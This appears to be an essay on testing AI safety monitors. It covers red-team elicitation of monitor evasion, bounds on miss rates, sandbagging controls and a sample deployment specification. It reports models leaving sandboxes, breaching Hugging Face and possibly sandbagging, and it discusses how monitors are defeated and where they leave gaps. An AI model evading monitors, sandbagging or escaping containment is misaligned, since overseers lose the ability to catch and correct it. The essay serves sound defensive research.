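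Nobody can meet this standard literally, because the possible prompts are endless. A workable version would cover every *kind* of prompt-based help, from the monitor's own instructions to automated search, and state the search budget. The literal standard also seems too strict for some deployments. A prompt found only after a million tries matters if an attacker can run that search, but an agent working on internal code is unlikely to encounter it by chance.

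Schulz asks for less in a trustworthiness case, because the monitor has to work only while the developer controls what both the model and the monitor know. But the claim still depends on the monitor's recall. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 independent red-team runs and the monitor flags none. The rate of flagged runs is then below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The model could still be producing misaligned reasoning in up to 0.6% of runs if the monitor catches half of such cases, or up to 6% if it catches one in twenty.

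A trustworthiness case can tolerate a weak monitor if the developer knows how weak it is. But measuring the monitor's recall while the model is trying to evade it still requires strong elicitation. The developer also has to infer the model's behavior in deployment from its behavior in tests, and that inference is weak when the model often suspects it is being tested.

Schulz treats training against the monitor separately. He asks how much optimisation it would take to defeat the monitor, and whether the model's ordinary training applied a comparable amount. He calls this comparison an open problem. Developers don't always know what pressure they applied. OpenAI, for example, found that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some models during RL. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

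### A stand-in at least as dangerous as the threat

Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into company code per month. Testers choose the measure, build a similar but safer task, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the real deployment. During elicitation, they replace the person or model they distrust with a *bounding adversary*, a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

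Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting the model, giving it tools or retraining it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates the most the model might do if something it encounters in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour.

For human attackers, the main question is how the red team's labour and skill compare with theirs. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for. The team would be weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published methods that a lone attacker would use.

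The number of attempts in a monitoring test also matters. Suppose 2,000 malicious users each try 50 prompts, or 100,000 in all, while ten expert red-teamers each try 500, or 5,000 in all. If one prompt in 20,000 defeats the monitor and everyone draws prompts independently, the malicious users have a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and the experts have a 22% chance. The experts may well write better prompts than this example assumes, but their skill alone doesn't make them a bounding adversary.

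What the model might do by itself is harder to bound, since there is no head count to compare. The natural stand-in is the same model with at least as much help as the deployed copy could gather. Testers would list what the deployed copy might have that the tested one lacks, such as weeks of work in the codebase, notes from earlier sessions or other copies to consult, and then supply those things. OpenAI already does something like this for containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from its training systems, or to contact agents they shouldn't be able to access.

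The bound holds only while the deployment stays the same, so Redwood Research would repeat the evaluation as prompting methods and tools improve. Repeating it works only if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can't respond to improvements made by someone who steals the model.

The last step, extrapolation, can fail even when the elicitation was good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories. Stronger elicitation might not have revealed these failures, because the original tests used the wrong tasks.

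Redwood Research's standard seems like the right one to aim for, but a team can't know it has met that standard just because it tried.

### Fixing what is easy to fix

Some of the evidence that elicitation was strong enough comes from how carefully the testers worked. Under UK AISI's protocol, researchers are supposed to set a baseline, run a pilot study, find and fix egregious failures, and try every prompting technique that could improve performance. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

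In a monitoring test, an egregious failure is anything that gets the model caught for reasons unrelated to its ability to hide. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 violations, but in 40 of those 90 runs the test software had copied the side-task instruction into a log that the monitor reads. Measured recall is 90%, but it would be 50% if the model would have escaped notice in all 40 runs without the fault. Testers have to fix the software and repeat those runs to find out where recall lies between 50% and 90%.

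Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model loses track of its side task halfway through. Testers should work on these using practice tasks, but should not try to fix them if they reappear in the final test. Otherwise, the result would measure how ingenious the testers were on those 100 tasks.

If testers write down a reason for every caught run, an outside reader can judge how many catches reflect a real limit of the model. UK AISI also has its researchers report negative results so that colleagues can see what failed. The testers could also state that they know of no easy way to improve the attack much, and a second team could then try to find one.

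A developer should require all this, but it isn't sufficient. A careful and well-documented team can still overlook the one approach that works.

### Does more effort still change the result?

Another criterion is that results on held-out tasks stop changing as effort increases. If ten times as much searching produces no more evasion, that is some reason to think the search has found most of what it can find.

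A flat stretch can mislead, however. If one prompt in 5,000 defeats the monitor, independent draws give these chances of finding it:

| Prompts tried | Chance of finding one that works |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

A team that stopped at a budget of 100 would probably have seen no change. Testers should therefore raise the budget in tenfold steps and continue well past the first step that produces no change.

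Noise can also hide a rise in the evasion rate. With 300 held-out tasks and a rate near 9%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a real increase of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. If the monitor misses nothing at any budget, the miss rate can't show a trend, but suspicion scores can. Suppose the monitor flags everything that scores 6 or more, and the average score for violations falls from 9.5 to 8 and then to 6.8 as the budget grows. The monitor may still have caught every violation, but it would probably miss some at the next budget increase.

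Testers also can't make up for omitting one kind of effort by doing more of another. On the multiple-choice sandbagging test, a tester who tried a hundred more ways of telling GPT-6 Astra about the monitor might have concluded that the monitor's recall had levelled off, even though simply instructing the model to evade the monitor made recall collapse. A plateau is convincing only if it holds for each kind of help that the threat could involve.

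The worst case is a model that deliberately underperforms. Its measured ability to evade the monitor would level off very smoothly, because extra prompts don't help a model that is getting caught on purpose. More data of the same kind can't reveal this, so testers need a model whose ability they already know.

### A model with a known ability to hide

A *positive control* is a case in which testers already know the right result. A method that doesn't produce that result is too weak. For elicitation, the control is a model that can definitely evade the monitor but doesn't by default.

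Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, which a password unlocked, show how testers can build a model with a known hidden ability. For monitoring, a developer could train a copy of its model to evade the monitor only when the prompt contains a password. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of this copy's violations without the password and 20% with it. A red team without the password then lowers recall to 35%, closing 60 of the 75 points, or 80% of the gap. If the red team had only lowered recall to 90%, a reassuring result from it on the real model would mean very little.

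Some controls need no special training. For example, if a new elicitation method leaves the monitor's recall high when applied to Astra on those sandbagging questions, the method is too weak, because a simple instruction lowers recall more. This control is easy, though, and passing it doesn't show that a method can bring out abilities that are harder to reach.

A few controls give limited assurance. If a method exposes all five of five hidden abilities, its true success rate on similar abilities could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Exposing twenty out of twenty would raise that lower bound to 86%. Redwood Research gives more weight to the variety of successes than to their number. It expects, on theoretical grounds, that training removes many kinds of underperformance, so a few very different successes would be strong evidence that it does.

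Besides the difference between planted and spontaneous underperformance, this check has two limits. A sufficiently capable model might hold back during the check too. And a control can only test whether a method recovers abilities that somebody has already seen, so no control can include an ability that no one knows how to bring out.

These limits apply to current models. The AI publication Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, but Astra's developer has no monitor that could reliably rule it out.

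Testers should distinguish a control for the monitor from a control for the elicitation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox in the recording, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A monitor that failed this replay would be useless. But OpenAI knew what to prepare for because it expanded the system after the attack, and the recorded agents couldn't respond to the new monitor. The replay is therefore no evidence of how the system would perform against a model that has learned of it and tries to avoid it.

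### What zero misses can show

Suppose the red team has done all it can and the monitor still catches everything. If the monitor's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 violations, the bound is 0.99%.

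| Violations, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*n* is the number of completed violations, so if the model completes only half of its 300 side tasks, *n* is 150 and the bound doubles. Repeated runs of the same task also add less evidence than runs of different tasks. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks may be equivalent to only 30 independent trials, which gives a bound of 9.5%.

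Increasing *n*, the number of test runs, cannot make up for weak elicitation. Suppose testers only instruct the model to hide its violations, and they find an upper bound of 1% on the monitor's miss rate. Suppose also that in deployment, 5% of violations come from copies of the model that have learned better ways to hide them, and the monitor misses 60% of those. The overall miss rate could then be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. Another 3,000 runs with the same instruction would tighten the 1% bound, but the testers still wouldn't know the 5% or the 60%.

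Whether a 1% miss rate can support a safety claim depends on how often the model misbehaves and what the developer does when the monitor catches it. At that rate, the monitor would have an 87% chance of missing at least one of 200 violations. If the developer withdraws the model as soon as the monitor catches it, the monitor only has to catch the first violation, so the chance of a miss before the withdrawal is 1%. But a developer that runs 100 copies might face 100 violations at once, before it could withdraw the model, and the chance of at least one miss would then be 63%.

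### Would enough pressure defeat any monitor?

One objection to such testing is that any monitor will fail if the red team pushes hard enough, so a pass shows only where the red team stopped. OpenAI similarly expects monitorability to degrade if training puts enough optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

The usual answer is that the pressure applied in testing should match the threat. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that safety engineers assess a system under stated conditions (its operational design domain) and don't require it to survive contrived scenarios. By this reasoning, the monitor of an internal coding agent needn't withstand months of RL against it if nobody is going to train the agent that way. Long also says that engineers usually focus on intended use and set adversarial use aside. Monitors can't be assessed that way, because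 their main purpose is to deal with an adversary.

The reply is right about where to put the pass mark, but testers should keep going after the monitor has passed. Suppose the threat is an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts. A monitor that breaks at 12,000 attempts and one that breaks at a million would both pass, but only the second would hold up if the attacker could make many more attempts than expected. If testers report the level of pressure at which the monitor fails, the objection is much weaker, because they then expect it to fail at some level.

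The reply also assumes that someone can describe the threat. Testers can estimate a human attacker's money, skill and access. They have much less evidence about a model's own ability to get around the monitor, and a developer in a hurry may assume a conveniently weak threat.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and commercial pressure to push those judgements towards approval.

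In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which include live monitoring with high recall, alerts that can pause a run automatically, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI would also keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover RL training, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers them far ahead of current practice but doesn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently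 advanced AI.

Requiring "high recall" is meaningful only if the requirement also states a level of elicitation, which is difficult to provide during training. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less sure of the model's alignment then. But the model keeps changing, so a thorough red-team test of one checkpoint may be out of date by the time it is finished.

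Westover's objection is strongest against the claim that a model is safe overall. A much narrower claim is that a monitor misses no more than a given share of specified violations when the model has specified help. Outsiders can check this claim and could find it false.

### A specification for one deployment

In this invented example, a developer uses one model as a coding agent for its own staff. The agent can read most of the company's repositories and can detect when the monitor blocks a command. It has no outside users and no live internet access.

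| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat | The model sabotages company systems on its own initiative |
| Claim | The monitor misses at most 2% of completed sabotage of the kinds tested, with 95% confidence |
| Monitor | Full-context, with a threshold that flags at most 1% of innocent sessions |
| Help with hiding | An instruction to evade, the monitor's scope and prompt, published strategies, and feedback on practice attempts |
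| Help with the task | A version with step-by-step guidance and a version without |
| Search | Budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, on 100 practice tasks |
| Final test | 300 new tasks, with one completed violation on each |
| Pass mark | No more than one miss, for the best attack from any budget |
| Positive controls | Five password-locked copies; the red team must get within 10 points of the recall measured with the password on each |
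| Expiry | Three months, or any change to the model, the monitor or the agent's tools |

The agent's everyday access justifies giving it the monitor's prompt and feedback during testing. The automated search adds a safety margin in case the model works out by itself what the red team needed thousands of attempts to find. The search has no direct counterpart in the deployment because no outside attacker is involved.

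The claim's 2% limit allows at most one miss in 300, because one miss gives an upper bound of 1.6% and two give 2.1%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% satisfies the claim but would pass only about 20% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 96% of the time. A developer whose monitor narrowly fails should rerun the test only with new tasks and should publish every result, because enough repetitions will eventually let a bad monitor through.

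If the model can't complete a task in ten tries, the testers replace the task and report that they did. Otherwise, readers wouldn't know that the 300 violations had been narrowed to the ones easiest for the model to complete.

The company also has to decide how quickly it will respond. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards reviewing its own internal coding traffic at least every 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If each step takes its full 30 minutes, sabotage could continue for 90 minutes before anyone stops it. The safety claim therefore can't cover harm that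 becomes irreversible within 90 minutes, and the company has to prevent such harm by restricting what the agent can reach.

Monitoring also takes compute and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If the invented company has 5,000 sessions a day, a 1% false positive rate would give its staff about 50 false alarms to clear each day.

Several threats fall outside the claim and need their own tests. An employee might give the agent malicious instructions, or a thief might retrain a stolen copy. The claim also excludes sandbagging, which even a full-context monitor may miss.

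The developer should keep checking after deployment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current traffic alongside red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents. OpenAI's first automated screen also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity it doesn't flag, so that layer can look for anything the screen missed. The company in the example could have people read 5% of the sessions that its monitor cleared. If the cleared sessions contained ten acts of sabotage, the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one, and the person reading it would still have to recognise it. The company should withdraw the claim as soon as one case is confirmed, even if the three months aren't over.
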